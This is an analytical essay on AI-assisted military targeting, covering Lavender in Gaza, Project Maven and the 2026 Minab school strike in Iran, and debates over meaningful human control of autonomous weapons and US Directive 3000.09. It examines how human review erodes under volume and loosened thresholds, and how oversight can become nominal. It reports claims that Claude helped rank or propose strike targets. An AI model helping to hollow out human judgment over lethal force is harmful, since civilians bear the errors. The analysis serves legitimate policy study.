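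A permissive policy on civilian deaths would make each of these mistakes worse, because an error in the list would kill the wrong person and everyone who lived with them. Yuval Abraham, who reported the story, told Democracy Now! that the targeting systems and the bombing policy together led to the deaths of entire families in their homes.

These accounts deserve to be taken seriously because six officers from inside the system gave them and the military confirmed that it uses AI. But the officers are anonymous, their most detailed claims concern the first weeks of the war, and later articles mostly repeat the same investigation without adding independent evidence. RUSI, a British defence think tank, accepts that AI could make targeting more precise, but its paper *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel's use of it was more about speed than accuracy.

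### How much time does each target get?

Suppose four reviewers each work ten hours a day, which gives the team 2,400 minutes. With 100 proposals a day, and then with 1,000, the average time for each is

$$\frac{4 \times 10 \times 60}{100} = 24 \text{ minutes} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{4 \times 10 \times 60}{1{,}000} = 2.4 \text{ minutes}.$$

A reviewer with 24 minutes can compare an old satellite image with a new one, look up the address and ask a colleague about anything odd, but one with 2.4 minutes can perhaps only read the summary. The command would need 40 reviewers to keep the review at 24 minutes.

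Longer lists and shorter reviews multiply each other's effects. If 2% of proposals are wrong, a list of 100 contains two wrong ones and a list of 1,000 contains 20. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the wrong proposals when they spend 24 minutes on each proposal, but only 20% when they spend 2.4 minutes. These catch rates are those of the careful and careless reviewers in the worked example, and linking them to review time is a guess. The team would then approve an average of 0.4 wrong targets a day from the short list and 16 from the long one, which is 40 times as many from a list ten times as long.

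The one published figure for Maven comes from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that an operator could sign off up to 80 targets an hour with it, compared with 30 without it, as The Conversation's *Gaza war* recounts. That is 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Signing off may be only the last step of a longer review, so the figures don't show how much attention each target received in total.

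Saving the operator time is not bad in itself. If software takes over copying coordinates from one program to another, the operator could still handle 30 targets an hour and use the time saved to check them, but an operator who signs off 80 an hour has spent all of that time on more targets.

### Maven in the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to analyse drone video. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018, according to Defense One (2026). Maven has since grown into a tool for planning attacks.

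US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in a later Pentagon investigation.

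Accounts differ on what Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did inside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents, while Air Force Times says that it ranked targets by strategic importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* goes furthest, saying that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Pentagon hasn't published an account that would settle whether Claude summarised files or proposed attacks.

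Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures may be out of date, and they matter most for vehicles and other things that software has to find in a picture. A large naval base is easy to find, but it is hard to know what each of its buildings is used for now.

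### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Other counts range from 157 to at least 175, the figure Iranian officials gave.

The school was on the same block as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and its building had once been part of the base. A fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images reviewed by the New York Times showed three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The school also had a website.

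The US military opened a formal investigation in March 2026. Within days, people briefed on its preliminary findings told the New York Times that the United States was responsible and that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated data. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had labelled the building a military target. In September, the Los Angeles Times published a fuller account from officials involved in the investigation, who described a series of missed chances to catch the mistake. Other reporting has identified more.

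| Chance to catch the mistake | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 | The note went into a tool with no connection to the official target database |
| Staff reviewed the site several times | Nobody updated the database |
| Newer satellite images showed the school | Planners used an image that was seven years old |
| Staff could request an extra check of the intelligence | It is unclear whether anyone did |
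| Specialists in civilian harm could review the site | None did, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one |
| Maven might have flagged the old data | Some staff expected it to, but it is unclear why |

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon hasn't released its report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that officials intend to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. So almost everything known about the investigation comes from unnamed officials. They agree about the outdated data, and satellite images independently confirm that the school was visible. Their explanations of why nobody noticed are harder to check.

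According to the Los Angeles Times, United Nations investigators concluded in September that US forces had not taken every practicable step to check what the building was. The investigators considered this failure worse than negligence.

### Did AI cause the strike?

No public evidence supports the simplest accusation, that an AI model classified a school as a naval base. The military label was years old and came from the Defense Intelligence Agency's data. In March, officials told the New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI caused the error and that this was unlikely. Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who had compiled the target list.

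AI may still have contributed to the mistake. Officials who spoke in September said that staff entered the site into Maven with its old label, and that it became a recommended target for the first day. A person working from the same label might well have picked it too, because the Revolutionary Guards' navy was a high priority.

The officials also said that some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. If that is right, it was a form of automation bias in which people fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since people can rely on software for a check it was never built to perform.

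AI's role in the strike therefore remains unproven. All these accounts include old data and inadequate human review. Speed is a plausible link between the two, because the order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to check each target, and Maven made it easier to prepare so many. But people chose that pace, and the same mistake can happen without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three people.

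### Could a targeting aid have spared the school?

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake at Minab. Software can compare each new satellite image of a site with older ones and flag a new wall or entrance. It can also search the web for every address on a list of thousands, which no human team has time to do. Reuters reported that a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review.

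The best argument for targeting aids is that they can check every address with little effort. This makes more verification feasible, which fits the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

There is little public evidence of how well software can catch mistaken targets. After the Minab strike, Palantir gave Maven a new function that looks through the intelligence behind a target for reasons to rule it out. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but the anonymous source gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many of the anomalies were real mistakes or how many mistakes the software missed. Using Minab as an example also relies on hindsight, because everyone now knows which address to search for. A fair test would include hundreds of sites whose status the testers know but the software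 doesn't.

Suppose such a check flagged 50 of 1,000 proposals. The four reviewers could spend 24 minutes on each, which would take 20 of the team's 40 hours. The other 950 would get about 76 seconds each, roughly half the time they would get without the check. This helps if the 50 include most of the mistakes. If they don't, the remaining mistakes get less attention than before, and reviewers may treat the lack of a flag as evidence that a proposal is sound. Some Central Command staff reportedly did this before the check existed.

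### Limits on a targeting aid, and how a command can loosen them

Targeting aids can have their own fixed limits. Ordinary code can hide a proposal that doesn't meet these limits, or block it from being sent for approval. Some of the limits depend much less on the learned component than others.

#### Minimum scores

A minimum score controls both the length and the accuracy of the list. The next table uses invented figures for a system that, like Lavender, scores people from 1 to 100.

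| Minimum score | People on the list | Correctly listed | Wrongly listed | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| 80 | 3,000 | 2,550 | 450 | 85% |
| 70 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 | 75% |

Lowering the minimum score from 90 to 80 triples the length of the list but multiplies the number of mistakes by nine, because the added people are more doubtful cases. A commander who wants more targets can get them this way in seconds, without any new intelligence.

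A high minimum confidence score gives little protection if the scores are inaccurate. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, as Air Force Times reports. A minimum score of 85% could have let most of its mistakes through.

#### Civilian-harm allowances

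A civilian-harm allowance is the number of civilian deaths a command will accept in one attack without asking a higher authority. If an attack is expected to kill more civilians than that, ordinary code can block the proposal. Whoever sets the allowance makes part of the proportionality judgement in advance, as with Arkin's table of military necessity, and applies one figure to many different targets.

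The comparison is simple, but it depends on an estimate of how many civilians are present. If planners believed that the Minab building was part of a naval base, they would have expected few or no children inside, so the strike could have met even an allowance of zero.

An allowance for civilian deaths in each attack also doesn't limit the total. With an allowance of five, 1,000 attacks could kill 5,000 civilians without breaking the rule, and no reviewer would have approved more than five deaths at a time. To limit the total, a command would need a running count, like the cap on a swarm's attacks, and would have to update it with the number of civilians each strike actually killed.

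#### No-strike lists

A no-strike list names protected sites, such as hospitals and schools. Like the cemetery rule in Arkin's governor, it works from coordinates. It needs no classifier or score, so it is the most independent of these limits. An entry for the school at Minab could have blocked the strike even if everyone at Central Command had believed the building was a barracks.

The list protects only the places that somebody has entered. A command can weaken it by removing a category or letting junior officers grant exceptions. Cutting the staff who update the list can also weaken it, even if no rule changes, because new schools may not be added.

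#### The age of the evidence

Minab suggests another limit, on the age of the evidence. Ordinary code could block any target whose newest image is more than, say, 90 days old, without AI or any judgement about what the image shows. This check would have blocked the school, whose image was seven years old, provided that the database recorded the date correctly.

A rule requiring recent pictures of each target would block many genuine targets. In Syria in the mid-2010s, US target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. A force that adopted the rule would have to take new pictures of every site before a war or attack fewer sites on the first day. The rule also can't guarantee that anyone looks at the new pictures.

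#### When every attack still has an approver

Suppose a command begins a campaign with a minimum score of 90, an allowance of zero civilian deaths and 100 proposals a day for its four reviewers. Two weeks later the minimum is 80, the allowance is five and the reviewers get 1,000 proposals a day. A person still approves every attack. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and a command could make the same statement in both weeks. (The targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 looks further ahead, to AI that starts actions while people monitor it.)

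A reviewer may not notice the change, because they see one proposal at a time and each looks much like the one before. The officer who changed the settings has made the larger decision, but their name may not appear in the records of any of the resulting strikes. An investigator who looked only at approvals would find a signature for every attack in both weeks. To see the difference, they would need records showing what the settings were, who changed them and when, and how many minutes each reviewer had.

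## Can limits set in advance amount to meaningful human control?

People can approve every attack and still leave most of the decisions to software. An officer who approves no individual attack, but sets the place, the time, the class of target and the number of attacks, might control a weapon better than a reviewer who approves 80 targets an hour. Whether that is so depends on what "meaningful human control" means. The advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. Diplomats now prefer other wording, but philosophers and lawyers still disagree about what the phrase requires.

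### The crew that surrenders

Suppose an officer sends a drone into a valley to attack enemy tanks between 14:00 and 15:00. The drone may make one attack. It has no radio link after launch, so nobody can call it off. Reconnaissance that morning found tanks and no civilians.

At 14:40 a damaged tank drives slowly into the valley and stops. Its crew turn the gun away, climb out and raise their hands. The classifier correctly labels the vehicle a tank and every check in the firing rule passes, so the drone fires and kills the crew.

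Nothing malfunctioned. The law protects people who clearly show that they are surrendering, but this drone can't recognise surrender. Much depends on whether the officer knew of a reason to expect one, such as having heard that crews from the same enemy unit had been giving up since dawn. On a quiet morning, the officer would have had no particular reason to expect a surrender.

### What does the commander have to know?

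Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, take an example from current practice, in which a pilot fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot gets all the information from sensors and computers, and another computer guides the missile, but Horowitz and Scharre still think the pilot has meaningful control. They contrast the pilot with a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. That person lacks meaningful control despite firing every shot.

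The pilot makes a judgement based on knowledge of the weapon, the target and the situation, and the person with the button doesn't. From cases like these, Horowitz and Scharre arrive at three components of meaningful control:

- The people using the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about its use.
- They have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
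- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the force has trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

On the quiet morning, the officer could meet all three conditions, as long as training had covered the drone's inability to recognise surrender. On the bad morning, the officer's information counts against launching, and an officer who launched anyway could hardly claim to have ensured that the attack would be lawful.

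Horowitz and Scharre deliberately leave out two requirements that might have saved the crew. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed both in 2014, saying that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody could call back a thrown rock.

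This is a good reason not to demand an abort option for every weapon, but it is less convincing for a weapon that searches for an hour. A rock is in the air for a few seconds, and the thrower picked its target. The officer decided at least 40 minutes before the drone struck, and chose a valley rather than this particular tank. Horowitz and Scharre include a time limit among the features that help keep a weapon controllable, and such a limit therefore matters much more for the drone than for the rock.

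### Must the weapon respond to reasons?

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a harder test with two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". *Tracing* requires what the system does to be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. Wood (2026), a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, quotes the passage on tracking and disputes it.

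The drone in the valley responds to one relevant reason, that the object is a tank, but not to the raised hands, so it fails the tracking condition on both mornings, however careful the officer was. It may pass the tracing condition if the officer understood the drone and knew what it couldn't recognise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail at tracking because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the many morally relevant features of their surroundings.

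Wood thinks we don't hold other machines to this standard. He imagines a smart thermostat that keeps an office comfortable for its owner, who can change the settings only early in the morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. A colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous then arrives for a meeting. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, but Wood says the owner still controls it and has failed to think ahead. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun and is using it criminally.

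Control in this sense is fairly easy to have, and having it does not excuse misusing the weapon. If the officer launched the drone on the bad morning, Wood could say the officer controlled it and used it wrongly.

If the colleague in the office complains about the cold, somebody can fetch a heater or move the meeting. The tank crew in the valley have made their wishes as clear as they can, but nobody is in a position to respond. The thermostat example shows that a person can control a machine that doesn't track every moral reason, but it doesn't show that such control is enough when the machine kills people and nobody can step in.

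### Extending a will and offloading it

Wood's own test is whether a weapon extends the will of the person using it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machines don't decide anything. They take inputs and produce outputs.
2. People control a machine if they understand it well enough to foresee what it might do, and know how to narrow the possibilities.
3. Limits on hardware, place, time and target profile narrow the possibilities before launch.
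4. So a competent person who sets those limits keeps meaningful control, even if nobody can intervene afterwards.

Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop, but not necessarily in the firing loop.

His main example is an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible user would keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving but enemy tanks are still operating. The user could also require several sensors to agree before an attack. On soft ground, where even a tank causes little vibration, it might make sense to switch off the vibration sensor.

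Wood compares a user whose weapon hits a bulldozer anyway to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier knows civilians might be inside and takes that risk, but still controls the grenade.

The surrendering crew are a harder case than the bulldozer. The user never meant to attack a bulldozer, whereas the officer ordered an attack on tanks in the valley and the drone found one. The attack therefore matched the order. If the officer had considered that a crew might surrender and accepted the risk, the drone also extended the officer's will in Wood's sense. If the officer never considered it, nobody really willed the attack. By analogy with the thermostat, Wood would presumably say that this officer also had control and neglected a duty. But then "control" means little more than launching a weapon one understands, and the moral judgment depends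 mostly on whether the officer met the duty to think ahead.

The officer could help the crew in advance by shortening the time window, avoiding the road that damaged tanks use to retreat, or forbidding attacks on vehicles that have stopped. The weapon in Wood's example detects engine noise, so it might not attack a crew who had switched their engine off. But it would also miss a tank waiting in ambush with its engine off, and it would still attack a crew who surrendered with the engine running.

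In his argument, Wood assumes that users act in good faith, requires them to be competent, and rules out weapons that keep learning in the field. He also says that the argument isn't necessarily a case for using autonomous weapons, because other legal and ethical principles might forbid a particular weapon or use.

#### Can a person in the loop have less control?

Wood claims that a system with a person in the loop can leave people with less control than a weapon with nobody in the loop. He calls weapons used in the way he recommends "will-extending", and says that targeting aids are often "will-offloading". A targeting aid's recommendation frames everything the person thinks afterwards, and people who come to trust the software more than themselves may end up just pressing buttons. But people who launch an autonomous weapon have to think beforehand about targets, bystanders and limits, because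 they know the weapon will soon be out of their hands.

This fairly describes a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each name, but not everyone who approves attacks. Wood accepts that design and training make a difference, and the West Point cadets rarely gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. If the drone had sent a picture for approval, the officer might have noticed the raised hands, even in a hurry.

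People can also leave decisions to a machine when they set limits. An officer might accept a default area suggested by planning software, or choose a programmed mode without asking what it permits. Wood sees a difference in kind between launching an autonomous weapon and using a targeting aid, but much of the difference he describes is between careful and careless users, and both kinds of machine will have some of each.

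### Rehearsing the decision

If control depends on thinking ahead, a force needs a way to make sure it happens. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", modeled on the advance care directive in which patients set out what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

The directive would come out of a long rehearsal. A commander would work through possible missions in simulation, together with lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience. They would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones, so that people could follow each step at a human pace. The commander would then sign a document covering, among other things:

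- what the system can do and the conditions it needs,
- which missions it may carry out, and within what limits,
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk,
- who answers for which functions, including the manufacturer's share,
- what the system must record for people to review afterwards.

Unlike a plain set of mission constraints, such a document also records what the commander considered. A team rehearsing the valley mission would very likely ask what happens if a crew surrenders. It could then tighten the limits, or write down that the commander had accepted the risk and why. If the mission went ahead unchanged, the directive wouldn't save a surrendering crew, but it would show that the question had been raised.

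Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. Advance care directives have been of some use, for example with dementia patients, but there is a lot of evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and it is very hard to discuss every possibility beforehand. Battles are at least as hard to foresee. Devitt replies that a force can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine won't depart from what the commander authorised. This is an advantage over a hospital, but it is also why the drone kills the crew. A commander also differs from a patient in authorising what happens to other people's bodies.

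*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser arrangement based on mission command, a practice in many Western armies in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, but let them decide how. A machine would likewise receive the commander's intent, along with limits and instructions about when to report back.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to send a message and a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves this decision. They see it as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate.

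For an ambulance, that seems right. For a weapon, it would mean that a limit no longer holds when the radio fails, which is when the limit matters most. A drone built on this principle might follow a fleeing tank out of the valley because that served the commander's purpose, and might spare the surrendering crew because killing them did not. But it would need learned components that could recognise surrender and interpret an intention, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that people may not always be able to predict what such a machine will do. A safer version would let the learned components do nothing except withhold fire, while ordinary code kept the outer limits fixed. Even then, the commander would have to set those limits on the assumption that the learned components might fail to withhold fire.

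### Has anyone judged this attack?

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, argue that people who share control with a weapon must always keep three roles: acting as a fail-safe when something goes wrong, being accountable, and exercising moral agency in the decision to use force. An officer who confines a weapon to a valley by drawing a box on a map before 14:00 can be accountable, but can't act as a fail-safe after launch. The officer has exercised moral agency over the valley as a whole, but has made no judgement about killing the particular crew of three or four men who surrender there at 14:40.

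Amoroso and Tamburrini are particularly worried about weapons like the Harpy NG, because civilians may suddenly appear during its nine hours in the air. They are much less worried about Iron Dome, which defends against incoming objects. They would therefore require a high level of human control over target selection and attack by default. States could agree internationally to allow less control for specific weapons and uses, if satisfied that people could still fill all three roles.

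This default partly answers one of Wood's main complaints, that requiring human control over "individual attacks" is a ban in disguise, which would outlaw missile defences that forces have used for decades. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, states could exempt missile defence without also exempting a drone that hunts tanks.

Wood also points out that an "attack" in law can be a larger operation, not just a single strike. On that reading, the officer who judged the valley did judge the attack. This is plausible for one valley and one hour. If the "attack" covered a whole province for a week, the officer would have judged almost nothing about any particular strike, so Wood's reply works only when the limits are tight.

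For the drone, a high level of control would presumably require someone to look at the tank before the strike. If the enemy jammed the link, the drone would hold fire and some real threats would get through. In return, the tank's crew would have a chance of survival, although the person looking at the picture could still miss their raised hands.

### Who answers for the deaths?

Horowitz and Scharre describe an "accountability gap", in which a weapon strikes the wrong target and nobody is responsible because no person chose that target. They cite the 2003 Patriot shootings as a real example. Philosophers often associate this worry with Robert Sparrow. In a passage quoted by Amoroso and Tamburrini, he defines an autonomous weapon as one complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, "there remains some uncertainty about which objects and/or persons it will attack". If an officer couldn't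 have known whom the weapon would attack, it may seem unfair to blame the officer, and there is no point in blaming the weapon.

Hepworth and colleagues reply that there is always a chain of responsibility, because a series of human decisions leads to any use of such a weapon. That is true, but every decision in the chain may have been defensible. On the quiet morning, the crew died even though the engineers had built what the force ordered, the reconnaissance was sound and the officer had set tight limits.

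Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility are that a person is free to decide, knows what they are doing and can reasonably foresee the consequences. The officer couldn't foresee this surrender, but could foresee that tank crews sometimes surrender and that the drone wouldn't detect it. So the officer is responsible for taking that risk. That is less serious than knowingly killing men who are surrendering, but the officer must still explain why the risk was worth taking.

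The opposite danger is that the blame falls on someone who had no real power. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt uses the term for soldiers who have lost their freedom to decide, their awareness of the situation or their ability to act because the system left them such a small role. The Patriot tactical director may be an example. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to abort a missile, though he probably didn't know it was heading for an aircraft.

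A force could create the same problem in the valley by giving one supervisor 20 drones to watch and five seconds to object to each attack. The supervisor would be blamed for the crew's deaths without a fair chance to prevent them. Setting limits in advance is better in this respect because the person held responsible has had time to think. But the commander can still become a scapegoat if staff pass on only some of the relevant information. Devitt says that a commander given partial information to suit somebody's agenda wouldn't have enough freedom of decision to be morally responsible.

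### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war as well as soldiers do, or better. They still object, because the law permits but doesn't require attacks on legitimate targets, so a soldier can always choose not to fire.

In his memoir of the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell describes an enemy soldier who jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot at him but didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed too much like a fellow human being. A weapon that attacks everything the law allows would have shot at him.

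This argument matters for a crew who haven't surrendered but are washing in a stream beside their tank. They are lawful targets, but a person might still decide to leave them alone. The argument isn't needed for the surrendering crew, because a weapon that obeyed the law perfectly would spare them.

Human emotions also make soldiers cruel, but Shany and Shereshevsky say that their argument rests more on choice than on compassion. As long as a person can do otherwise, neither the soldier nor the target has to believe that the outcome is already fixed. They concede that their argument could be outweighed if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, and that it would be weaker if designers could build weapons that sometimes held back as people do.

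The officer who sets the limits also has a choice, and could exclude tanks that are driving away from the front or allow one attack where the law would permit ten. Limits set in advance therefore preserve some of the freedom to show mercy, but they remove the possibility that someone will see a particular man and change their mind. Shany and Shereshevsky define meaningful control as the ability to intervene in the targeting decision during an engagement, so advance limits alone could never meet their definition.

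They also see an important moral difference between autonomous weapons and targeting aids, at least for human dignity, because a person still makes the final choice when using an aid. Wood thinks the aids can create the greater moral hazard. The two sides disagree about how much a person's choice matters when that person mostly follows the machine.

### Does the standard add anything to existing law?

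Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, doubts that meaningful human control is a legal obligation. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, she points out that the law of armed conflict requires weapons and their use to comply with existing rules, but doesn't explicitly require human control.

She examines the three elements that Article 36 proposed in 2013:

- **Information.** People planning an attack need adequate information about the target, the area and the weapon's effects. Trabucco says that the law already requires this, so the element adds nothing.
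- **Action.** A person must take a positive step to start the attack. She accepts that approving an attack counts as meaningful control, but says that requiring it removes the advantage of autonomy.
- **Accountability.** The people responsible must answer for the outcome. She considers this vital but separate from control, because it comes into play after the attack and doesn't affect how the weapon behaves.

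Only her first objection is that the standard repeats existing law. Her second, about cost, implies that requiring human approval would add something to that law. The third is also questionable, because officers who expect to be held responsible for an attack may well set tighter limits.

Trabucco looks for human control throughout a weapon's life, from its design to the planning of an operation and the attack itself. She imagines a drone that asks an operator to approve a strike on a vehicle heading for a residential area. With one second left and the operator still deliberating, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because designers and planners had already made important decisions. One was to let the drone fire without an answer. The drone would have held fire if its firing rule had treated a missing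 authorisation as a refusal.

The same approach spreads the decisions about the valley among several people. Designers could have made the drone ignore vehicles that had stopped, planners could have kept a radio link, and the officer could have chosen a shorter window. Trabucco doesn't claim that control at these stages necessarily amounts to meaningful human control.

The standard would probably add nothing for the surrendering crew on the bad morning. The launch was probably illegal under existing law, because the officer knew that crews were surrendering and sent a weapon that couldn't recognise surrender. On the quiet morning, the officer may have taken every feasible precaution, in which case only an additional rule, such as a requirement that a person look at each target before the strike, would have forbidden the attack.

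## What do military policy and international law require?

The officer who launched the drone on the quiet morning may have broken no existing law. Armed forces can hold themselves to stricter rules, and states can agree on new ones. The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and it does not require a person to approve each attack.

### Directive 3000.09

US Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09, treats a weapon as autonomous if software selects the target. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the first version, annotates the version that took effect in January 2023 in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

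The main requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise this judgment by approving each attack or by choosing the area, time and class of target. Officials decide what level is appropriate for each weapon and use. This flexibility makes sense for a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, but it also makes the standard hard to enforce. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

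The limits on time and place are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within the timeframe and geographic area that the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only time. Scharre concludes from the change that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography.

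This rule comes close to a mission constraint but is looser. A commander who intends to hunt tanks across a whole province for a week could satisfy it. The directive also doesn't cap the number of attacks or require ordinary code to enforce the limits. Designers could comply while relying on a learned tracker to keep attacks inside the area, as long as they convinced the testers that it worked.

#### Testing

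Tests have to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. The 2012 version required measures that would "ensure" this. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. It is arguably also more realistic, since no test can guarantee a classifier's error rate.

The directive doesn't give a figure for how much confidence is sufficient, and it doesn't set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The Pentagon's research and engineering office is supposed to oversee work on those thresholds.

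The directive defines "failure" broadly to include jamming, decoys and human error as well as faulty code, so testers can't dismiss an unintended engagement because the enemy caused it. But minimising failures only means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

Testing continues after a weapon enters service. Engineers have to check that software changes haven't damaged critical safety features, and the military service that owns the weapon has to watch for changes where the weapon operates that require new tests. Fixed mission limits make part of this work easier. When somebody retrains the classifier, engineers have to measure its error rates again, but they can check fairly quickly that the code still blocks attacks outside the mission area.

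Operators' displays must also clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. If Hawley's account of the Patriot launch at the F/A-18 is right, such a display might have prevented the launch.

### Who has to approve the weapon?

Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, but nobody has to approve each attack. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

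At the first review, reviewers check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to things that aren't targets. They also check that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they look at test results, training and the full legal review.

A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Learned components can lose much of their accuracy on new terrain, so an approval for desert fighting shouldn't automatically cover farmland. It is less clear whether retraining a classifier on more photographs changes the "system algorithms" enough to need another review.

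Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode,
- supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects,
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against objects,
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as jamming.

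The exemptions follow the type of target and the purpose, and the results can be surprising.

| Weapon and use | Senior review under the 2023 directive? | Must a person approve each attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on the tank a pilot marked, with no other mode | No | The pilot has already selected the target |
| Supervised missile defence for a crewed base | No | No |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from incoming objects | No | No |
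| Drone that searches the valley for tanks | Yes, twice | No |
| Sentry gun that selects people as targets | Yes, twice | No |

A weapon such as Patriot, used under supervision to defend a base against missiles, would seem to qualify for the second exemption. The "objects" in this exemption can have people inside, since Scharre includes aircraft and vehicles among the permitted targets. The exemption is reasonable for weapons that have to react within seconds, but it relies on supervision, which didn't prevent Patriot from killing three friendly airmen in 2003.

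The 2012 version also allowed the defensive exemption only if people were at the weapon's location, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped this condition. A supervisor may now depend entirely on a network connection, which the enemy can attack.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 wording, the relevant officials had to request a waiver together, but the 2023 wording lets any one of them do so. A weapon that skips the review must still meet the requirements for human judgment, limits and testing, but it might reach the battlefield without anyone outside its own programme checking that it does.

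Under these rules, the valley drone from the previous section could be approved. Its hour-long window and small area satisfy the limits. It has no radio link, so it would have to stop attacking once it could no longer stay within those limits. The officials would have to decide whether launching it involved enough human judgment. They might refuse because it can't recognise surrender, or allow it only where surrender is unlikely.

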